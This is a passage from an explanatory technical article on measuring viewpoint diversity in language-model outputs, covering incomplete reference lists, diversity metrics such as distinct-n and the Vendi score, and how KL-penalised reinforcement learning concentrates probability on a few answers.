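Surveys are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions. For each rating, Gemini received the person's written view and their ratings of the other seven models' answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging those seven ratings gave an error of 0.70.

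The paper's main result for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. To get it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recomputed all the scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. In every round, seven of the eight models kept their human ratings, which raises the correlation. The rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their human scores is only about 0.26.

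Much of the disagreement between the judge and people comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first with a score of 0.329 and people ranked seventh with 0.226. Without Claude, the correlation rises to about 0.68. The judge's errors also differed slightly by participants' political party. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to discard weak candidates before a human study, as the researchers propose, but not to decide which of two similar models represents people better.

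A more accurate judge would not find missing views either. The judge predicts how survey participants would rate a new answer, so including a view that none of them held does not raise the answer's score.

### When people fall outside a region drawn from other people

If a list comes from a sample of people, a second sample from the same population can show how much the first one missed. OvertonBench does not include this test, but *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) applies a version of it to three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

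For each task, they randomly split the human responses into a reference sample and a held-out sample of equal size, with 2,000 responses in each for the rope and fan fiction tasks and 500 in each for the words. They turned every response into an embedding and drew a neighbourhood around each reference response, using the median distance from a reference response to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour as the radius. Together, the neighbourhoods cover responses that resemble at least one response in the reference sample.

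Yang and colleagues then computed two measures for a set of model responses as large as the held-out sample:

- LLM Coverage is the share of reference responses that have at least one model response within the radius.
- In-Boundary Rate is the share of model responses that lie inside the region.

They correspond roughly to coverage and validity, with resemblance to the human sample standing in for being a view that people hold. The researchers computed both for the held-out people as well, which gives a benchmark for what a human sample of that size achieves. The model figures below are averages over five open models at two settings for randomness:

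| Task | Coverage: held-out people | Coverage: models | Inside the region: held-out people | Inside the region: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 88.9% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Ten unrelated words | 89.4% | 38.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% |
| Fan fiction | 88.5% | 46.7% | 89.9% | 96.6% |

Between 7 and 10 percent of the held-out human responses fell outside a region drawn from other people's responses to the same task. Model responses fell outside it less often, so a reward that treated everything outside the region as invalid would penalise human responses more often than model responses.

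The models also reached common kinds of response more often than unusual ones. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference responses from central to peripheral and compared how many the models and the held-out people reached. On the rope task, the model with the best coverage reached 70 percent as many reference responses as people did overall, but only 41 percent as many among the most peripheral three-tenths of responses. In fan fiction, 89 percent of the human passages that the best model reached named a character from the books, compared with 60 percent of those it missed.

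A finite sample of political views, like any finite sample, leaves out other members of the same population, and holding back some participants would be a useful check on any survey-based list. The 90 percent figure does not apply to political views, because it depends on the radius, the embedding model and the task. Two texts can also have close embeddings without sharing their content. Human and AI judges compared fan fiction passages that counted as covered to the nearest model passage and found the events clearly similar in only 32 percent of pairs.

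Models may also favor common opinions, but the evidence for this is weaker. In OvertonBench, larger groups tended to rate models' answers higher, but the correlation was only 0.25. Unlike a short story, a political answer can also deliberately set out several positions. The models in the creative study were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Estimating the views nobody has listed

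Ecologists use statistical methods to estimate how many species they missed when surveying a forest. The same methods work for viewpoints if the data record how many people expressed each one.

Suppose that 100 randomly chosen people each give one reason for or against compulsory voting, and a researcher sorts the answers into 20 distinct views. Eight of the views occur once, four occur twice and the rest more often. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next person's view is not among the 20:

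chance of an unlisted view ≈ views seen exactly once / number of answers = 8/100 = 8%

The reason is that an answer's view is missing from the other 99 answers only if that view occurred once in the sample. This is true of 8 of the 100 answers, so an answer drawn at random from the sample has an 8 percent chance of expressing a view that none of the others do. The next person's answer should express a new view about as often. With a sample this small, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

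The rule estimates how many *people* hold unlisted views, and not how many such views there are. The missing 8 percent might share one view or hold dozens. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives an approximate lower bound on the number:

missing views ≥ (views seen once)² / (2 × views seen twice) = 8² / (2 × 4) = 8

The formula follows from how often a rare view turns up. A view expected to occur *m* times in the sample has a probability of about e⁻ᵐ of occurring zero times, *m*e⁻ᵐ of occurring once, and (*m*²/2)e⁻ᵐ of occurring twice. The square of the second probability equals twice the product of the other two. If all views were equally common, the expected numbers of views seen zero times, once and twice would obey the same relation, and solving it for the number seen zero times would give the formula. When some views are rarer than others, the Cauchy–Schwarz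 inequality shows that the expected number of missing views can only be larger, so the formula gives a lower bound.

In the example, the list contains 20 of at least 28 views. A response that matched the whole list would get full marks but cover at most 20/28, or about 71 percent, of the views people hold. The eight or more missing views are also rare, since together they are held by about 8 percent of the population.

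Both estimates rest on the following assumptions:

- The answers are independent random draws from the population that the list is meant to represent. If the survey never reaches Christadelphians, their view does not enter the estimate.
- Each answer expresses one view. Answers with several views call for a different version of the formulas.
- The researcher sorts the answers correctly. Treating paraphrases as separate views creates false singletons and raises both estimates. Merging distinct views usually lowers them.

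Most lists violate the first assumption. The formulas, if applied to repeated lists from GPT-4, would estimate what GPT-4 has yet to write rather than what people think. Reddit commenters read one another before posting, so their comments are not independent. PERSPECTRA records each opinion only once, so it lacks the frequencies the formulas need.

OvertonBench comes closer, and one of its questions shows how much the result depends on how participants are sorted into groups. The algorithm found 13 groups on the question about gay conversion therapy. The weighted scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report for it imply that there were 61 participants, with 50 in two groups and one in each of the other 11. Good–Turing then gives an 11/61, or 18 percent, chance that the next participant would form a new group.

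Chao1 gives a less believable answer. If both of the larger groups have at least three members, no group has exactly two, so the basic formula divides by zero. The usual correction gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 missing groups, for a total of 68. Americans are unlikely to hold 68 distinct positions on conversion therapy. More probably, some of the 11 people held a common view, but the algorithm split them off because they voted unusually on the few statements they saw. A researcher would need to read what they wrote before counting them as 11 viewpoints.

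Neither formula tests validity. The argument that ballots waste paper would count as a missing view if one person in the population believed it.

### The same problem in search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked with incomplete lists for decades. To score an engine, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but no one can read half a million documents for each of 50 queries. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore uses pooling. Participating teams submit ranked results, the organisers merge the top documents into a pool, and assessors judge only those. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. Soboroff (2010) calls this "the pooling assumption" and adds, "Clearly it is not true". An engine gets no credit for finding a relevant document outside the pool,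 just as an AI gets no credit for a valid unlisted view under a closed-set coverage reward.

*How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found that comparisons between systems in TREC were reliable but that recall was overestimated, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. According to a summary by NIST, the study found no bias in TREC's main collections against systems that had not contributed to the pool. The relevant documents that the pools missed were spread roughly evenly across systems, though heavily concentrated in certain queries.

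To check for such bias, researchers can delete the relevant documents that only one team found, as if that team had never taken part, and see how much the test collection changes (slides from CLEF, a European evaluation forum, 2020). The equivalent for viewpoints would be to delete the entries that only one community or model supplied, then rescore its answers.

The reassuring result did not hold for every collection. As collections grew, pools of the same size covered a smaller share of the documents. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* showed that overly small pools favour relevant documents containing the words of the query's title. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues describe pooling as "inherently biased" against systems that did not contribute to the pool. A short list of viewpoints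 could similarly favour arguments that share the question's framing. On compulsory voting, the first arguments to come up are likely to be about duty, turnout and freedom, and a religious objection to politics as a whole may come up much later.

One response is to stop counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref, which uses only documents that assessors have judged. It rewards a system for ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones:

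bpref = (1/*R*) × the sum, over relevant documents, of (1 − irrelevant documents ranked above it / *R*)

*R* is the number of documents judged relevant to the query, and only the first *R* documents judged irrelevant count. Suppose that *R* is 2 and a system returns four documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant. The first relevant document scores 1 and the last scores 1 − 1/2, so bpref, their average, is 0.75. The unjudged document has no effect. Ordinary precision counts it as a mistake and would be 2/4.

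To test the measure, Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted more and more of the judgements from three TREC collections and checked whether the ranking of systems changed. They treated two rankings as equivalent if their correlation was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical. With a variant of bpref suited to queries with few relevant documents, the rankings stayed equivalent until half the judgements were gone in the noisiest collection and three quarters in another. The most common measures were less robust when many judgements were deleted.

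Applied to viewpoints, the same principle would leave unlisted views out of the validity calculation until someone judged them. This would remove the penalty on the religious objection, but it would also remove the penalty on the argument from paper.

The experiment also made the problem easier than it is in practice. It deleted judgements at random, which hurts no system in particular, but the views missing from a list are more likely to belong to small or little-heard groups. Buckley and Voorhees had a related doubt about their own measure, bpref. A good system that is novel enough might find documents for reasons the pooled systems did not share, and they wanted more research before trusting bpref to score such a system fairly.

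Incomplete lists are a more serious problem in training than in evaluation. TREC's assessors judged documents after the systems had produced their results, so no system had learned from the gaps in those judgements. A closed-set coverage reward applies its list thousands of times while the policy is still changing, so even a list that ranks finished models correctly can train a policy to replace unlisted views with listed ones.

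## Can diversity of views be measured without a list?

Several measures compare a model's responses only with one another, so they need no reference set and cannot penalise a valid view for being unlisted. They show how much responses differ in wording and, less reliably, in meaning, but not whether a view is valid, whether anyone holds it, or which views are missing.

### Distinct word sequences

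The simplest measure, distinct-n, counts sequences of *n* consecutive words:

distinct-n = different *n*-word sequences / all *n*-word sequences

Suppose one model answers the question about compulsory voting twice, with "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should be voluntary". The answers contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/8, or about 0.63. A second model answers "Voting should be compulsory" and "Everyone must cast a ballot". All nine words are different, so distinct-1 is 1. The second model scores higher even though it took the same position twice, while the first took opposite ones. Counting pairs of adjacent words gives the same ranking, with scores of 4/6 for the first model and 7/7 for the second.

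### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem by placing paraphrases close together. The usual measure, mean distance, is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses.

But Fu and colleagues found that shared words can make different positions look alike. Two opposite answers about compulsory voting may look more alike than two answers that agree but give different reasons.

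Mean distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large sample is spread evenly over *m* unrelated views, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/*m*. It is 0.5 for two views, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight, so going from four views to eight adds half as much as going from two to four.

### Contradictions

Fu and colleagues used an entailment model to check whether a response implied a listed view. Such a model can also estimate the probability that two texts contradict each other. Averaging this probability over all pairs of answers gives a measure of diversity that should distinguish an answer that says "compulsory" from one that says "voluntary", even if they share most of their words.

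This measure detects disagreement over a conclusion but misses variety in the reasons for it, because different views often don't contradict each other. The religious objection to voting and the argument from personal liberty support the same conclusion, and a person could accept both. Suppose five of ten responses favour compulsory voting, five oppose it, and each contradicts only the five on the other side. Then 25 of the 45 pairs are contradictions, whether each side gives five different reasons or repeats one.

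### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species dominates, the number is lower. The Vendi score extends this to items that are partly similar, and a user can calculate it as follows:

1. Build a matrix K that holds the similarity of every response to every other, with 1 for each response's similarity to itself.
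2. Divide K by the number of responses, *n*.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/*n*. These numbers describe how the sample divides among independent directions of variation. For a valid similarity function they are never negative, and they add up to 1, as probabilities do.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A term with λ = 0 counts as zero. For three responses, the results are:

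| Responses | Eigenvalues of K/3 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
| All unrelated | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

In the middle row, the entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.637, and e^0.637 is about 1.89. The score is below 2 because one of the two views appears twice as often as the other.

The Vendi score doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated views doubles, but mean distance does not. It also reveals duplicates that an average can miss. When Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules differed on average but included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

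The score still depends on the similarity values used to compute it. If two of the three responses have a similarity of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, the score is 2.35, whether the similar pair are paraphrases or express opposite positions in similar words.

Rare views also contribute little. If 99 of 100 responses express one view and the last expresses an unrelated one, the score is only 1.06. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, address this with a family of scores that differ in an order, *q*:

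Vendi score of order *q* = (Σ λᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare items. With *q* = 0.1, the same 100 responses score 1.72. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order is useful for capturing minority views, but it gives the same extra weight to rare nonsense.

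### Counting answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names, for example, does not count as new.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model as a classifier on 1,000 of them. To count the distinct answers in a sample, a program uses the classifier to compare each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups among *k* answers is distinct_k. The paper reports that the classifier was right on 79 percent of the 100 remaining pairs, though an appendix gives 71 percent. One answer may need many comparisons, so errors can accumulate.

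The benchmark also has a utility score, which gives each new answer a quality rating from 1 to 10 and each repeated answer zero. Later answers count for less, because the formula assumes an 80 percent chance after each answer that the user will ask for another. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or for the best car of 2023. The models are old now, but four of the results show why a count of distinct answers needs a measure of quality beside it:

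| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of any model tested, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Models with low counts could still produce alternatives. When the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

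### Agreement with human judgements

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, devised an early test of whether such measures track meaning. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then picked one response and rephrased it five times. A good measure should score the first set higher than the second. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the type of set, where 0 means no relationship:

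| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings came fairly close to human ratings and did much better than word counts. But the test contrasted texts that differed in content with texts that paraphrased each other. It did not separately test opposite positions expressed in similar words, which is the harder case when measuring diversity of viewpoints.

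More recent evidence is less favourable to embeddings. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied correct solutions to mathematics problems, where two solutions can look alike but use different methods. They selected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. Two annotators from a pool of 17 judged whether each pair used the same approach. They agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest.

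Distances based on two-word sequences and on embeddings both sometimes disagreed with these labels, for example by being larger between two versions of one method than between two different methods. Lee and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. The first was that correct solutions share much of their text whatever their method, such as the conditions of the problem and the format of the answer. The overlap between solutions was 61 percent in the median problem, and both measures did worse on problems with more overlap. The second cause was paraphrase. After a language model reworded solutions and changed their notation, pairs that used the same method were further apart than original pairs that used different methods.

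Both causes have close parallels in answers about voting.

To test more measures, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by approach. Its judgements matched the human labels on 85 percent of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed. The researchers then built equal-sized sets of solutions and checked whether each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. Existing measures did well when comparing a set with one approach to a set with two, but much worse with two against three or three against four. This is a serious limitation for Overton pluralism, since the religious objection may be the sixth view in a response that already has five.

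Cosine distance was also the weakest of three measures at comparing individual pairs, while overlap of two-word sequences was the strongest for two of the three models that wrote the solutions. This reverses the order that Tevet and Berant found, so a measure that works for one kind of text needs checking again before use on another.

A measure can also become unreliable once it is used as a reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded varied wording in training, the wording stayed varied but the number of approaches fell.

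### Opinions in simulated discussions

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, applied mean distance, a count of clusters and the Vendi score directly to opinions. Yao tested seven models on 100 questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems. The models received varying amounts of information about the person they played, from none, to a one-sentence occupation, to a biography of about 150 words. They gave single answers, answered three rounds of interview questions, or took part in a discussion among five simulated people.

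Long answers and conversations contain greetings, facts and repetition, so a language model first extracted each separate opinion as a sentence. Yao checked 398 extracted opinions and judged 98 percent to be correct. A program then turned the opinions into embeddings and compared them.

For single answers, adding an occupation raised the mean distance by 0.03 to 0.08 for all seven models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation lowered it for three of them. Raising the temperature, a setting for randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect.

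The most informative result for measuring disagreement comes from a follow-up with one model. Yao changed the instructions for the last two rounds of the group discussion:

| Instruction | Opinions per question | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the discussion | 71.7 | 0.723 |
| Seek agreement | 94.6 | 0.690 |
| Bring out disagreement | 120.4 | 0.716 |
| Add views not yet expressed | 79.6 | 0.680 |

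Telling the simulated people to disagree produced many more opinions but didn't increase the distance between the opinions' embeddings. Yao attributes this to rebuttals staying close to the topics of the statements they answer. That may be right, but the measure can also miss disagreement, because a rebuttal can take the opposite position on the same topic in much the same words. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the range of views failed to widen or widened in a way that embeddings don't capture.

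Cluster counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how similar two opinions must be to count as one. For one model without a persona, the average count was 61 with a similarity threshold of 0.55 and 183 with 0.75. Giving the model an occupation increased the number of clusters at the lower threshold but reduced it at the higher one. This is partly because the model expressed about twice as many opinions without a persona. Yao therefore draws equal numbers of opinions from each condition for the main comparisons, but the number of "views" still depends on the threshold.

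Two other embedding models gave similar rankings of the conditions by mean distance, but it is less certain that people agree with the models. In 84 judgements, annotators compared an answer from a persona with only an occupation to one from a persona that also had demographic details. They called the occupation-only answer broader 38 percent of the time and the other answer broader 29 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The two ratings of the same pair matched only about half the time. When the second persona had a full biography, people chose its answer as broader 27 percent of the time and the occupation-only answer 44 percent of the time, although mean distance had favoured the biography on most models. The annotators compared single answers, not whole sets, and Yao does not present the study as a validation of the measure.

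### Valid, held and missing views

If a model's responses contain five equally common, unrelated arguments about compulsory voting, their Vendi score is 5. Adding either the religious objection or the argument that ballots waste paper, in equal proportion, raises the score to 6. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly and advise using a separate measure of quality. A general quality rating, such as the one in NoveltyBench, may remove gibberish, but it does not show that anyone holds the remaining views.

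Two sets of opinions can also have equal scores but contain different views, because the score measures only how spread out the opinions are. In Yao's study, interviews and group discussions with the Kimi model had almost the same mean distance, 0.752 and 0.755. When both used the same five personas, 89 percent of the opinion clusters from each had no close match in the other. Some of this mismatch is sampling noise, since two random halves of one set of opinions left about 29 percent of clusters unmatched. That baseline comes from answers without personas, which were less varied, so it probably understates the noise here.

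Scoring a human sample in the same way gives a target for the amount of variety. Friedman and Dieng did this with image captions. Five captions by different people had an average Vendi score of 4.88, while five from a model using beam search, which looks for the most probable text, scored about three. The gap shows that the model's captions lacked variety, but finding out what was missing requires comparing their content with the human captions.

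Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compare the views in human and model-written book reviews without a prewritten list. For each of 100 books, they took 1,500 reviews from Goodreads and used 1,000 to build the categories. A program split these reviews into sentences, turned the sentences into embeddings and grouped them into "aspects", such as remarks about a character or the writing style. It then described each review by how many of its sentences fell into each aspect, and sorted the reviews into five "perspectives" per book. The researchers compared the remaining 500 human reviews of each book with reviews by five models.

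When Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews using different personas, its reviews covered 98 percent of the aspects but only 34 percent of the perspectives. Held-out human reviews covered 98 percent of the perspectives. Gemini mentioned nearly everything that reviewers mention but combined it in much the same way each time. GPT-4.1 mini, given the same personas, covered the fewest aspects of the five models but the most perspectives, so coverage of aspects poorly predicted coverage of perspectives.

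A perspective in this sense is mainly a mix of subjects, and may not capture a reviewer's verdict. One cluster contained both a sentence doubting that a book belonged on lists of top reads and sentences urging people to read it. The method also misses views that are absent from its human data. It discards sentences that fit no cluster, so a view that only one or two reviewers express will probably be lost before the comparison begins.

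## Why does reinforcement learning concentrate on a few answers?

Diversity collapse is the loss of variety in a model's outputs during post-training. Reinforcement learning can cause this loss even when it works as intended, because the policy that maximises the training objective may produce only a few answers. The training algorithm can also narrow the range of answers further than the objective requires.

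### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response *y*, π₀(y) the same probability for the starting model, and R(y) the reward. The KL divergence between the two models is a sum over all possible responses:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β is the penalty coefficient. Since R(y) equals β ln e^(R(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into one sum:

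−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β))]

The terms π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The policy does not affect Z, and the KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar short proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

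Z cancels when comparing two responses, *a* and *b*:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The ratio between two responses' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β. In the voting example, covering one more listed view adds 0.3 to the reward, which with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. Two responses that were equally likely at the start end up at about 95 and 5 percent.

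The coefficient β determines how much extra reward a response needs to make up for starting out rarer. With β = 0.1, a response with five listed views ends up as likely as one with four if it starts out 20 times rarer. A smaller β would make the five-view response the more likely of the two, and a larger β the less likely.

### What happens to an unlisted view

Suppose that the starting model gives only three kinds of response to the voting question, with the linear rewards from the earlier example. With β = 0.1, the optimum is:

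| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed views | 1.5 | 90% | 94.5% |
| The same four, plus the religious objection | 1.5 | 5% | 5.2% |
| Three listed views, plus the religious objection | 1.2 | 5% | 0.3% |

When including the objection doesn't lower the reward, answers with it remain 18 times rarer than answers without it, but it nearly disappears when it displaces a listed view. The share of answers that mention it falls from 10 to about 5.5 percent, and lowering β further would not raise that share again.

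A coefficient of 0.1 is also large by current standards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues describe 0.001 as common in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. *AGPO* (2026), which trained a model on mathematics problems, compared coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 and recommends 0, which removes the penalty. Fu and colleagues don't include β in the training settings they list for OP-GRPO, so we can't use these figures to predict what happened in their runs.

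GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are 1 and −1 however small the difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the optimum for groups of two when only two answers are possible. If one answer always scores higher, its odds grow by a factor of e^(1/β), whether the gap in reward is 0.01 or 0.3. For β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

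With a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every response that the starting model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents collapse, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never reach a user.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence for the loss of variety. The reverse direction, KL(π‖p), averages over the policy's own responses and mainly penalises it for producing what the target *p* rarely produces. The forward direction, KL(p‖π), averages over the target's responses and mainly penalises the policy for omitting what the target often produces. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that the reverse divergence is infinite if the policy gives an answer that the target never gives, and the forward divergence is infinite if the policy never gives an answer that the target does.

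For example, suppose that the target divides its answers almost equally between a case for compulsory voting and a case against it, and that the only available policies are the two in this table:

| Distribution | Case for | Case against | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Evenly spread policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

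Researchers call the reverse divergence mode-seeking (a mode is a peak in a distribution) because it is lower for the one-sided policy. They call the forward divergence mode-covering because it is lower for the evenly spread policy, even though a third of that policy's answers are nonsense.

Both labels describe policies that can't match the target exactly, since an exact copy would have a divergence of zero in either direction. Lambert explains that imitating sample answers minimises a forward divergence. This training can pull probability away from a model's existing abilities to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning may move only the part of the distribution that it is training. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect existing abilities better, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the labels.

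### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is flexible enough to approximate complicated targets, so the shape of π* matters more than the direction of the divergence. They call a target multimodal if all its high-reward responses have high probability. Two common settings prevent this. The first is a small β, which concentrates probability on the top-scoring responses even when others score almost as well. The second is equal rewards for good responses, in which case those the starting model rarely produced remain rare.

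Using a forward KL penalty, KL(π₀‖π), changes the optimum to

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the result is about 86 and 14 percent instead of 95 and 5. With β = 0.001, the lower-scoring response falls to about 0.2 percent. That is far more than the reverse penalty would leave it, but it is still rare. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward penalty has the same optimum as a reverse penalty on a transformed reward that ranks the responses in the same order.

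The direction of the penalty can still affect training in practice. A forward penalty clearly outperformed a reverse one in an experiment reported in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). This result does not contradict the formula above, because that penalty tied the policy to a modified copy of itself rather than to the starting model.

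GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor, *z*, the good response that the starting model finds most probable. Every other good response then earns

R(z) + β ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

The bonus exactly offsets a response's initial rarity, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the voting example, the threshold is 1.5 and the four-view response is the anchor. Adding the religious objection raises the reward from 1.5 to about 1.79.

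MARA would also reward the argument that ballots waste paper. A response with four listed views and that argument earns 1.5 as well, so it passes the threshold. If it started out 9,000 times rarer than the anchor, its new reward would be about 2.41, well above the reward for the response with the religious objection. The method works as intended only if every response above the threshold is good, and a coverage reward does not check unlisted views.

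In tests on chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues counted distinct answers with a method from NoveltyBench. The average was 4.0 both before training and after GRPO. After MARA, it was 4.1 with a reverse penalty and 4.6 with a forward penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

### Drift toward answers that are already common

Training can also make a policy narrower than the optimal one. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. The optimal policy keeps the two answers in their starting ratio, but all but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

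Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In their simplified model, the policy chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and has a separate adjustable score for each. Training follows the exact average update, without sampling noise. If *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the average reward, then

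rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose that outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so *a* is 0.2 for both A and B. But A's update is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while B's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though their rewards are equal. When the equations are solved numerically, A is about ten times as likely as B by the time C has fallen to 1 percent, up from three times at the start.

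Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards or a KL penalty, is broader than their proof supports. The drift needs at least one worse outcome, because *a* is always zero if every outcome earns the same reward. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls equally rewarded outcomes back toward their starting ratio. The drift is most likely to matter when the penalty is weak or absent, or when training stops long before the optimum.

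The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each response's reward by the share of the sampled group with the same outcome. In the simplified model, each outcome's final probability is then proportional to its reward. The three kinds of response in the earlier table would end up at about 36, 36 and 29 percent, so the religious objection would appear in nearly two thirds of answers.

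Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions and a complete list of them. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and measured the share of valid solutions that repeated sampling recovered:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
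| Logical expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the method depends on recognising when two responses have the same outcome. A program can do this for a causal graph, but two essays on voting will almost never be word-for-word identical. If each essay counts as its own outcome, the method scales every reward in the group equally and changes nothing. If the program instead groups essays by the listed views they match, it treats essays with and without the religious objection as the same outcome, so the method does nothing to protect the objection.

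### Matching a distribution within each group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL for the loss of variety and try to approximate the forward direction. Computing the forward divergence directly would require samples from the target, which are not available. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), therefore sets a target only for the responses in each sampled group:

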